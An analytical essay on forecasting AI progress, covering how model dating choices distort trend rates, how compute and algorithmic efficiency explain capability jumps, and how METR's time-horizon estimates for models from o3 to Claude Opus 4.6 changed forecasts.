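The research moves at the same speed in all three cases. In general, if the lag changes by m months for every month that passes between the ends of training runs, then

apparent rate = rate by training date / (1 + m)

Here m is −1/3 when the lag shrinks and +1/3 when it grows.

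A false speed-up of this kind has to end, because a lag can't fall below zero. Once the lag settles at two months, the apparent rate returns to 16 points a year, but later models stay 5.3 points above the old line because the public gets each one four months sooner. A chart of release dates therefore appears to change slope while the lag is shrinking, but the lasting effect is a level shift.

Lags that vary at random scatter the points around the trend. If the lags typically differ by two months from model to model, and the time horizon doubles every four months, this scatter is half a doubling even when every score is exact. That would account for all the scatter in the ten-model series used earlier. Random lags also make least squares underestimate the rate, because it treats the dates as exact. The underestimate is roughly 5% with ten models spaced a quarter apart and 20% with four.

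Developers can also differ in how long they hold finished models before release. Anthropic's trend line on the ECI was about three months behind OpenAI's, but the same gap could appear if both finished equally capable models at the same time and Anthropic released its models three months later.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but had, in some sense, finished training it by August 2022. That was three months before it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck describes the gap as about seven months from the end of pretraining to release. OpenAI kept testing and improving the model during those months, so the released version was probably better than the August one.

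On the ECI, GPT-4.5 scored about 11 points more than GPT-4 and came out just under two years later, a gain of 5.8 points a year. Dating GPT-4 to August 2022, when it finished pretraining, and leaving GPT-4.5 at its release date cuts the rate to 4.4. If GPT-4.5 also finished pretraining seven months before its release, dating both models by the end of pretraining brings the rate back to 5.8. OpenAI hasn't said when GPT-4.5 finished, so an analyst who backdates only GPT-4 creates an apparent slowdown by dating the two models differently.

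The backdating also lengthens the flat stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, from about a year to a year and a half.

### o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a model it called o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that the model scored 76% on a test of abstract reasoning, or 88% with far more computing power. OpenAI released o3 the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium setting.

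OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the December and April versions were different models. It had tuned the released April version for chat and given it less computing power per question. The December version had also trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while OpenAI said it had not trained the April version directly on the test. Because of these differences, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall in the score came from the model itself. A chart should show two models, each dated to the month of its scores.

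METR tested the April version, which had a time horizon of about 90 minutes, compared with 39 minutes for o1. OpenAI released the full o1 in early December 2024, after announcing it and releasing a preview in September. The gain from o1 to o3 is 1.2 doublings, and the time it took depends on the dates:

| Dates used | Gap | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Release of both models | 132 days | 109 days |
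| Announcement of both models | 99 days | 82 days |
| Release of o1, announcement of o3 | 15 days | 12 days |

Only the release dates make sense here. Dating o3 by its announcement places its score four months before OpenAI released the model that produced it. The last row also mixes two definitions and makes growth look nine times as fast as it does by release date.

### How lags have changed

Evidence up to early 2026 suggests that lags became shorter. Buck writes that competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them. Earlier, OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from the first signs of the project in November 2023.

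The dates when outside testers got access give indirect support. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled and a person spot-checked, reports that OpenAI recruited testers for GPT-4 about seven months before release. Testing of GPT-4o began about ten weeks before release, and Apollo Research received Claude Opus 4.6 12 days before. But these dates depend on when developers share a model as well as when they finish it. METR received o1-preview only nine days before release, despite the ten months of secrecy.

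Shorter lags between the end of training and release could explain part of the speed-up in 2024, but probably not most of it. Suppose the lag was still seven months when the ECI trend sped up in April 2024 and had fallen to one month by December 2025. The models released over those 20 months would then have finished training over 26 months, and the later rate would fall from 15.5 points a year to 11.9. That is still 44% faster than the earlier rate of 8.3. The actual correction is probably smaller, because the testing of GPT-4o suggests that lags had already fallen by spring 2024.

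Longer training runs widen the gap between the start of training and a model's release. Epoch AI found that the time frontier language models spend in training had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace, a three-month run becomes a six-month run in two years, so the methods a developer chose at the start are older by the time the public sees the model.

In 2026, some lags grew again. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists three cases by the middle of the year: Anthropic had used Claude Mythos internally for four months without a general release, and the US government had delayed Claude Fable and restricted GPT-5.6. A version of GPT-5.6 released in July scored about two points below the ECI trend. The trend rises 14.2 points a year, so a delay of seven weeks would account for the whole shortfall.

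In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The gap in ability is the rate of progress multiplied by the lag, so a large gap doesn't prove that lags have lengthened. At 8.3 points a year, a seven-month lag puts the internal model 4.8 points ahead. At 15.5 points a year, a lag of under four months produces the same gap.

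But the report also describes a debate about keeping future models for internal use only, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. If the typical lag before release grew from one month to seven over a year of training, public scores would rise a third more slowly than the scores of models inside the companies. A later burst of delayed releases would then look like a jump. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the pretraining of one model to improve security. That delay moves every later date together, so it is a real slowdown, not a dating error.

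### A sharp bend in release dates

Changes in the lag between the end of training and release are too small to explain some bends. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss for models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted these figures by release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. The end of pretraining would be the natural date for this measure. But a changing lag could produce the whole bend only if the models OpenAI released over six months had finished pretraining at dates spread across three and a half years.

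A release date can still make research that took much longer appear to have happened all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from around March 2026 then combined two years of research in one release. If so, the trend in released models makes research look slower than it was before March and faster than it was afterward. Choosing a different date for the finished model would not fix this, because the ideas in it were developed at different times.

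The chart's dates are also inconsistent at its right-hand edge. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes OpenAI's horizontal axis as "release or evaluation date", since the internal model shown there has no release date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham show that model but leave it out of their fit, so the fit uses only one definition of date.

### Models released close together

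The choice of date matters most when two models come out within a few weeks of each other. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 160 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes. Their developers released them five days apart, which gives a doubling time of six days. METR published the two results 30 days apart, which gives a doubling time of five weeks. Neither is a useful estimate of the rate of progress, because the two companies had been working in parallel for months.

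Even with perfect dates, a short gap magnifies errors in the scores. If each score has an independent standard error of s, the rate between two models has a standard error of

√2 × s / gap

GPT-5 Pro's 90% interval on the ECI is 3.6 points wide, which implies an s of about 1.1 points. With that s, the standard error of the rate is about 3 points a year when the models are six months apart, 9 when two months apart, and 19 when one month apart.

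Comparisons between successive models have become less informative as releases have become more frequent. According to *The Release Clock*, the average gap between Anthropic's releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. With the same measurement error, a rate calculated from two successive releases is four times as uncertain at the 2026 gap as at the 2024 one. Fitting a line through all the models avoids most of this problem, because the difference between two models released close together has little effect on the slope.

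### Handling dates in practice

An analyst should choose one definition of a model's date before looking at the results, apply it to every model, and check that each date refers to the version that was tested. Public release is usually the best default because it is the only date available for nearly every model. Release dates are enough for forecasting what the public will be able to use, even if the lag before release is changing, but in that case the forecaster has to predict the lag as well as research progress.

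Dates also need error bars. Epoch AI's ECI data table gives upper and lower bounds for each score but only a single release date. That is fine for forecasting releases, but when the release date stands in for the end of training, the analyst should draw each lag between the two from a plausible range, refit the line many times, and report the spread of the resulting slopes. For the pair of models at the start of this section, an error of one week either way in each date could put the rate anywhere from 39 to 62 points a year. Over a two-year series, the same errors in the first and last dates would change the rate by only about 2%.

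Some of the simulations should make the lags shrink or lengthen steadily instead of drawing each one independently, because the errors that bend a trend are the ones that drift in one direction.

The most useful check is to plot the trend using two definitions of a model's date, such as public release and estimated end of training. A speed-up that appears in both plots is unlikely to result from the choice of date, whereas one that appears only by release date may just mean that developers are releasing models sooner after training. But a chart of training dates omits recent models that developers have finished and not yet released. If developers hold back their strongest models longest, recent progress will look slower than it was.

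Outsiders can rarely fill that gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did include unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

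## Explaining a jump by its inputs

A forecaster who knows what went into a surprising model can sometimes predict whether later models will keep up with it. For example, if the developer used far more chips than usual, the score of its next model depends partly on whether the developer can afford another run of that size. This evidence is available before the next model comes out, so it helps when the forecaster can't tell from the scores alone whether the surprising model is an outlier or the start of faster growth.

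### Compute, efficiency and other inputs

The simplest accounting splits progress into two parts. One is growth in training compute. The other is growth in algorithmic efficiency, which rises when new methods reach the same score with less compute. Multiplying compute by efficiency gives effective compute, and the usual assumption is that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points:

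points gained per year = k × (log₁₀ g_C + log₁₀ g_A)

Here g_C and g_A are the factors by which training compute and efficiency grow in a year, and k is the number of points gained per tenfold increase.

Epoch AI estimates that g_C has been 5 for frontier language models since 2020. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grew about sixfold a year. Together these give 30-fold growth in effective compute a year. Epoch AI also reports that the ECI record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so k is 14/log₁₀(30), or about 9.5. On these figures, compute contributes 6.6 points a year and efficiency 7.4. The split is rough because the three estimates come from separate analyses of different periods.

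Inference compute, the compute a model uses while it answers, needs to be counted as a separate input when it changes a lot. In ARC Prize's tests of the first version of o3, using far more of it raised the score by 12 percentage points.

Efficiency gains usually include gains from better training data, which may be the larger part. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of design and dataset, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. From the oldest to the newest, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

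### A run five times larger than usual

Suppose a developer trains a model with five times as much compute as the trend would predict for its date, using ordinary methods. Effective compute normally grows 30-fold a year, so the extra factor of five is worth

log 5 / log 30 = 0.47 years, or 5.7 months of normal progress

That is 6.6 points on the ECI. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it is 1.4 doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by about 2.7. The answer doesn't depend heavily on the efficiency estimate. If efficiency grew only threefold a year, the larger run would be worth 7.1 months, and if it grew twelvefold, 4.7 months.

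What happens next depends on the size of later runs. The table shows the lead over the old ECI trend line, in points, for four possibilities. In the first three, the developer makes one run at month 0 that is five times larger than the trend. In the last, there is no single large run, but run size grows 25-fold instead of fivefold for one year.

| Size of later runs | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
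|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the old path at once | 6.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No growth until the old path catches up | 6.6 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fivefold growth a year from the higher base | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 25-fold growth for one year, then fivefold | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The first row is an outlier. In the second, the developer has spent next year's budget early, so for a year its scores rise only through better efficiency, at 7.4 points a year instead of 14. Someone who saw only that year would think progress had slowed. The third row is a level shift, the natural forecast if the developer has permanently raised its budget.

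In the last row, the rate of progress rises to about 20.6 points a year while compute grows faster. When compute growth returns to normal, so does the rate, but the lead remains. One fivefold jump and one year of 25-fold growth therefore end at the same level. A higher rate lasts only if some input keeps growing faster, which is much harder to pay for than one large run.

A forecaster who knows about a large run in advance should raise the prediction before measuring the surprise. In the earlier changepoint example, a surprise of 1.5 doublings raised the probability of a new rate from 5% to 22%. If the forecaster had known that the run was five times larger than usual, the prediction would have included 1.4 of those doublings, and the remaining 0.1 would be no evidence of a new rate.

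### Reasoning models and the speed-up of 2024

A change in inputs is a plausible explanation for the 2024 speed-up. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and developers' growing focus on reinforcement learning. Both inputs started from a low base, so developers could increase them much faster than total training compute.

The pretraining losses in oaoage's summary of Kaplan's article help separate the effects. Lower loss is better. The AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

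| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in pretraining, and o3 gained another 6.5. This pattern is strong evidence that the later stages of training, together with longer reasoning, caused most of OpenAI's gains at the time. It doesn't show how much each of those two inputs contributed, because o1 and o3 also use more compute when they answer. Some of GPT-4.5's 10 points may also have come from better post-training.

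The faster rate must be temporary, the argument goes, because the growth started from a low base. In an invented example, reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute in September 2024, then grows 50-fold a year while the total grows fivefold. Its share therefore grows tenfold a year, reaching 10% after one year and 50% after about 20 months, in May 2026. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total budget. Longer reasoning has a similar limit, because customers pay for the extra text and have to wait for it.

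The rate might fall only partway back, though. Before reasoning models, the ECI record rose by about 6 points a year. If 50-fold growth in reinforcement learning supplied the other 8 points of the later 14-point rate, each tenfold increase added 4.7 points. Fivefold growth would then add 3.3 points a year, for a total of about 9.3. This assumes that each tenfold increase keeps adding the same amount, which is far from certain.

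The scores since 2024 show no such drop. The record rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 147.1 with o3 seven months later, or about 18 points a year. It then rose at 13.5 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The slight apparent slowdown depends on o1-mini's score, which has a 90% interval five points wide. Starting from o1 instead gives 13.4 points a year up to o3, almost the same as the later rate. Epoch AI describes the whole rise as linear.

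The invented example predicts a slower rise after June, to about 166 by November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, and Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time from the same month shows no sign of a slowdown either. The commentary predicted a slowdown that could come as late as 2027, so its forecast could still turn out right, but the faster rate has already lasted more than two years.

However, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, so another input may now matter most. Anthropic has also improved its pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's charts, describes an unreleased model from November with a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2.

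The gains from reinforcement learning could therefore have slowed roughly on schedule while faster pretraining hid the slowdown. The low-base argument may be correct for reinforcement learning and still give a bad forecast of total progress. To predict that the overall rate will fall, a forecaster also needs a reason to think no other input will speed up in time to offset the slowdown.

### Gemini 4 Argon

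In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate and that its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. The company credited the high score to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development.

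If that account is right, Argon should count as a level shift at most. More compute also raises later scores if Google keeps its runs at the new size, and better organisation can have a lasting effect on the level without speeding up progress in every later year. As background on the organisational part, an unnamed engineer told Fortune (2026) in August that Google usually responds to serious underperformance with a huge reorganisation and a reallocation of compute and priorities.

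Outside tests suggest that much of the jump was Google catching up. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 53 on the benchmarking firm's own index. That is 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class, but Gemini 3.8 Flash had already scored 11 points above 3.1 Pro Preview. Argon only matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so its score is weak evidence about the pace of the whole field.

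Part of Argon's score may come from using more compute at inference. It wrote an average of 62,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, about 2.3 times GPT-6 Astra's 27,000. The scores alone don't account for this difference. Testing both models with the same token limit would show how much of Argon's score depends on its longer answers.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, emphasised a different cause, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He called it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

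This and the October report can both be true, even though they seem to conflict, because an input can supply a large part of the growth without making growth faster. Perhaps the easiest improvements have already been made, and researchers without AI help would now raise efficiency only fourfold a year. If AI help multiplies that by 1.5, efficiency still grows sixfold a year and the index stays on its old line. AI help then accounts for nearly a quarter of the efficiency gain, measured in logarithms, and progress would slow without it.

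The figures on code fit this reading. The News International reports that the share of Google's code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. If writing code were the main bottleneck, a change this large should eventually make the index rise faster. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, and improvements made over the summer may not reach a finished model until later.

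Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing a more recent period, or the pace of releases. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI help can make releases more frequent, but so can shorter delays between training and release. The October finding is the better guide to the index up to Argon, because it is directly about acceleration. Google hasn't published the scores needed to tell whether the index has risen faster since then.

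### How much outsiders know about compute

This kind of accounting needs reliable figures for the inputs, and outsiders' figures have often been wrong. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. The 10²⁶ operations figure mentioned earlier is an upper limit for most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many used far less, according to 机器之心.

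"Most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN's post on these figures points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The disclosure therefore doesn't rule out large runs as the cause of Anthropic's biggest jumps.

A wrong compute figure changes the explanation of a jump. If analysts believe that a model used 5 × 10²⁶ operations when it used 10²⁶, they will credit the size of the run with 5.7 months of progress that came from better methods. They may then expect progress to pause until the developer can afford a larger run. But if every estimate for a developer is too high by the same factor, the error cancels out of the growth rate, just as a constant release lag does.

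Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. With fivefold growth in compute and sixfold growth in efficiency, efficiency supplies only 53% of the total on a log scale, which is too little to call dominant. But if the compute behind successive Claude models only doubled in a year and effective compute still grew 30-fold, efficiency would have grown 15-fold and supplied 80%.

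Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. That compute isn't part of the final training run, so its results appear in the accounting as efficiency. A developer that doubles the compute it uses for experiments could progress faster even if its training runs stay the same size.

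More disclosure from developers would make it easier to explain a jump by its inputs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate their compute, along with how much of their research AI performs and how well they oversee AI agents. Figures for several years would be far more useful than a single snapshot, since the explanation depends on how the inputs changed.

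### Efficiency absorbs the errors

Analysts estimate efficiency across the whole frontier indirectly. They estimate how fast effective compute must have grown to explain the scores, divide by the growth in training compute, and attribute whatever growth is left to efficiency. A threefold error in one model's compute therefore becomes a threefold error in its efficiency. That is equivalent to 3.9 months of normal progress, or about one doubling of a time horizon that doubles every four months, which is as large as many of the surprises a forecaster wants to explain.

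Problems with the tests also end up in the residual. The essay *AI in 2025* describes apparent progress as an unknown mixture of real gains, hidden contamination (test questions or close copies of them in the training data) and tuning to particular benchmarks. Contamination and tuning raise scores without adding compute, so the accounting attributes those gains to better algorithms.

Estimates of efficiency vary widely as a result. If Patel and Han's two factors multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold a year. The two estimates measure different things. Patel and Han used published designs and public data, left out reinforcement learning, and trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so their figure is a poor guide to the frontier. Still, the gap shows how much an estimate depends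 on what the analyst includes.

The size of the runs matters because some methods work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. If a developer adopts the method while moving from the smaller run to the larger one, the method's contribution is 1.1-fold measured at the old scale and fourfold measured at the new one. Both figures are correct, and the difference between them comes from combining the method with the larger scale.

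For a single surprising model, this problem is usually small. If the benefit in Davidson's example grows evenly with each tenfold increase in compute, a run five times larger gets about 20% more effective compute from the interaction, which is worth less than three weeks of progress. Davidson argues that the distortion is small if companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, as they probably do. The problem becomes serious in comparisons across many years.

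Access to a company's internal evidence doesn't remove all ambiguity. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

### Explanations found after the fact

A forecaster can easily find an input that seems to explain a surprising score. The model may have had a larger training run, newer data, more reinforcement learning, longer answers or a reorganised team. If each of these five inputs stands out in 30% of ordinary models, and they vary independently, then 83% of ordinary models have at least one that stands out. Finding one after a jump therefore has a Bayes factor of at most 1/0.83, or 1.2, which barely supports the explanation. If the forecaster had named a single input beforehand,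 finding it would have a Bayes factor of up to 1/0.3, or 3.3.

A forecaster should also look for large inputs that didn't produce a jump. Grok 4 had a huge training run, for example, but Claude models trained with far less compute have outscored it. Anyone who explains high scores by large runs has to count such cases too.

Knowing an input in advance doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In August 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch noted that Google had begun pretraining Gemini 4 in late July, on its largest compute budget ever. FutureSearch's median forecast for the release was 15 June 2027. Argon became generally available on 13 October 2026, five months before the forecast's 10th percentile. Either Google trained the model far faster than expected or Argon came from a different run. If it came from a different run, the compute budget that seemed to explain Argon's score did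 not contribute to it.

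## How the time-horizon trend responded to new models, 2025–2026

Between February 2025 and February 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about one hour to about 12 hours. Forecasters began that period with good evidence that the horizon doubled every seven months, and slight evidence, from a few recent models, that the doubling time had fallen to about four months. They could compare both rates with each new record.

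The table shows how far four models are from two trend lines, measured in doublings. Both lines start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. One doubles every seven months and the other every four.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Distance from seven-month line | Distance from four-month line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | about half to double | +0.4 | +0.2 |
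| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | about half to double | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | +2.0 | +0.8 |

The intervals for o3 and GPT-5 are approximate, based on METR's remark that errors used to be about a factor of two in either direction. The first three scores come from METR's original tasks, and the last comes from the enlarged suite of January 2026.

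o3 and GPT-5 were the same distance above the seven-month line, which is what a one-time jump would produce. The distance grew only with the two Claude models, as it would after a slope change. Against the four-month line, only Opus 4.6 was much of a surprise.

Published estimates of the doubling time since 2019 fell only slightly, from 212 days in March 2025 to 196 in January 2026, and then to 188 in a fit that included models up to April 2026. The record time horizon had risen twelvefold, but the fit also included six years of earlier models, which limited the change.

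### o3

OpenAI's o3 caused its biggest surprise before METR tested it. Wildeford recalled in *GPT-5* that the results OpenAI showed in December 2024 were far beyond what people expected, but that the release was slow and underwhelming by comparison. The December results came from an earlier version of o3 that METR never placed on its chart.

The release version of o3 came out seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a 56% longer time horizon. Those two scores alone imply a doubling time of about 11 weeks. But in April, the trend lines for seven-month and four-month doubling times were still less than a fifth of a doubling apart, while the measurement error was about a whole doubling in each direction. Forecasters could infer from the score that o3 was probably better than the old trend implied, but almost nothing about which of the two doubling times was right.

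### GPT-5 and the jump that didn't come

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with the previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). The gain was about a third of a doubling. The 80% time horizon rose from 20 minutes to 25.

One reader took the 25-minute 80% horizon as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. The scenario's faster-than-exponential curve reached four hours by the end of the year, which would have required the horizon to double about every six weeks from 25 minutes. Another reader noted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was about 75%, while the scenario projected 85% by the end of August.

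Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote a fuller assessment soon afterwards and concluded that full automation of AI research was further off than he had thought. At the start of 2025, he had estimated a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029. He lowered that to about 15%, and lowered his estimate for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

At first sight this is odd, because by his own figures progress had sped up. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. (He dated o3 by its release. Dating it by its announcement would have moved its gain into 2024.)

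This is because he had expected faster progress than the trend. Developers were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, and he had thought this might produce a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. From o1's 39 minutes in December 2024, that would have required a doubling about every ten weeks. Several developers had also finished training runs much larger than GPT-4's, again without a very large jump. So GPT-5 was above the old trend line but below the fast scenarios that made up much of his probability for 2029.

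Going from 25% to 15% takes the odds from 1:3 to about 1:5.7, a Bayes factor of roughly one half. He therefore treated the year's evidence as about half as probable if full automation was coming by 2029 as if it wasn't. That is a moderate update, and most of it wasn't about GPT-5. In a reply under the post, he explained that he had used the release as an occasion to write up what he had learned all year.

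Greenblatt also thought the data were consistent with a one-time bump at o3, followed by progress closer to the historical rate. The scores weakly support this. From o3 to GPT-5, the time horizon rose by 0.57 doublings in 113 days, a doubling time of 197 days. But if each score has an independent standard error of half a doubling, the standard error of that gain is 0.7 doublings, which is larger than the gain. The two scores are therefore compatible with anything from no progress to a doubling time of two months.

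Another reader suggested that GPT-5 was a poor guide to what OpenAI could build. The company may have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, to keep serving costs down, while it developed better ones. If so, GPT-5's time horizon was low for commercial reasons, and later models would return to the trend. Greenblatt instead took GPT-5's apparently modest pretraining as some evidence that OpenAI expected weak returns from pretraining. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss after February 2026 counts against that reading, at least as a forecast.

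He expected a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years, and for some months the forecast was close. GPT-5's time horizon was about 3.5 hours on METR's enlarged suite, so a 170-day doubling time implied 5.5 hours for late November. METR measured 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The same doubling time implied 7.4 hours for early February, and METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval that includes 7.4.

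### Claude Opus 4.5

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, 25 days after the model's release. Its score was twice the value on the seven-month line, but its uncertainty interval was wide enough to include both lines.

The interval was wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's January update raised that number to 31, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.2 to 2.3 times the estimate.

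The essay *How to game the METR plot* argued that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's method. In its account, once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will continue the trend. The essay also showed that a model's time horizon can be calculated from its overall accuracy alone. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that the trend stays exponential with other curves too. The researcher attributed the trend to tasks being spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length and to models' raw scores on those tasks rising at a roughly steady rate.

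The essay is right that the time horizon mostly restates accuracy in more intuitive units. But the logistic curve doesn't force accuracy to rise steadily from month to month. If models stopped solving new tasks, the time horizon would stop growing. The dependence on accuracy is a more serious problem for single scores, because once long tasks become scarce, a handful of tasks can greatly change one model's time horizon.

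### Claude Opus 4.6

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its time-horizon chart on 20 February 2026, with an estimated time horizon of about 14.5 hours. It added OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex the same day, but Opus 4.6 drew most of the attention. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a step in curve fitting that discourages extreme parameter values. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours.

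The correction removed 2.5 hours, more than GPT-5's time horizon when METR first measured it. On the chart's logarithmic scale, that is only about a quarter of a doubling. But the correction lowered the estimates for earlier models less, so it also made recent growth look slightly slower.

Opus 4.6's odd failures on easy tasks could lengthen its 50% horizon because METR lets each model's curve have its own steepness. Nguyen and Fithian tested this method against one that makes all models share a single steepness, using results held out of the fitting. The shared version did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. It would be a sensible default for a model near the top of the suite, where the data constrain the curve's upper end least.

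### How few tasks decide a high score

A rough calculation shows why the interval was so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, five of which take at least 16. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour time horizon should succeed on about half of the 31, or 15 to 16. Doubling the time horizon to 24 hours should add only about five successes, for a total of 20 or 21.

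Luck in the choice of tasks can easily account for a difference of five tasks. If a model had an even chance of solving each of the 31, the number it solved would vary from one set of tasks to another with a standard deviation of nearly three and a 95% range of more than five either way. Shorter tasks add some information, but only through the assumed shape of the curve. Models also tend to solve or fail tasks in the same family together, so the effective number of tasks is smaller than 31.

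The interval is also lopsided, with a lower end less than half the estimate and an upper end more than five times the estimate. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. The five it never solved are a large part of why the estimate isn't higher.

Suppose we resample these 19 tasks, allowing repeats, as METR does with its whole suite. About one draw in 40 contains at most one failure. With so few failures to constrain it, the fitted curve can shift far to the right. A 95% interval also leaves out one draw in 40 at its upper end. METR's actual procedure is more elaborate, but it has the same effect.

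To fix this, METR needed more tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do, and it needed to time people doing them. Running the model more often on the same tasks would have helped little, and the human times for some long tasks would still have been guesses.

### Cotra's revision

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. On 5 March, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

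This was a large revision. The January forecast gave only about a 1% chance of passing 100 hours, assuming its upper half roughly followed a normal curve on a logarithmic scale.

Opus 4.6's score of 12 hours explains part of the increase in the forecast for December from 24 hours to 100. The January forecast implied a doubling time of about 5.8 months, starting from Opus 4.5's five hours. At that pace, the record would have been 6.6 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, so the actual score was 0.85 doublings above the trend. Treating that whole gap as a level shift and keeping the old pace would have raised the forecast for December to about 43 hours. The remaining 1.2 doublings, from 43 hours to 100, have to come from faster growth. The new forecast implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

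In the earlier least-squares examples, a surprise of one doubling raises the forecast for a year later by 0.5 to 1.4 doublings. Cotra raised the year-ahead forecast by two doublings after a smaller and very noisy surprise, which is more than the chart alone justifies.

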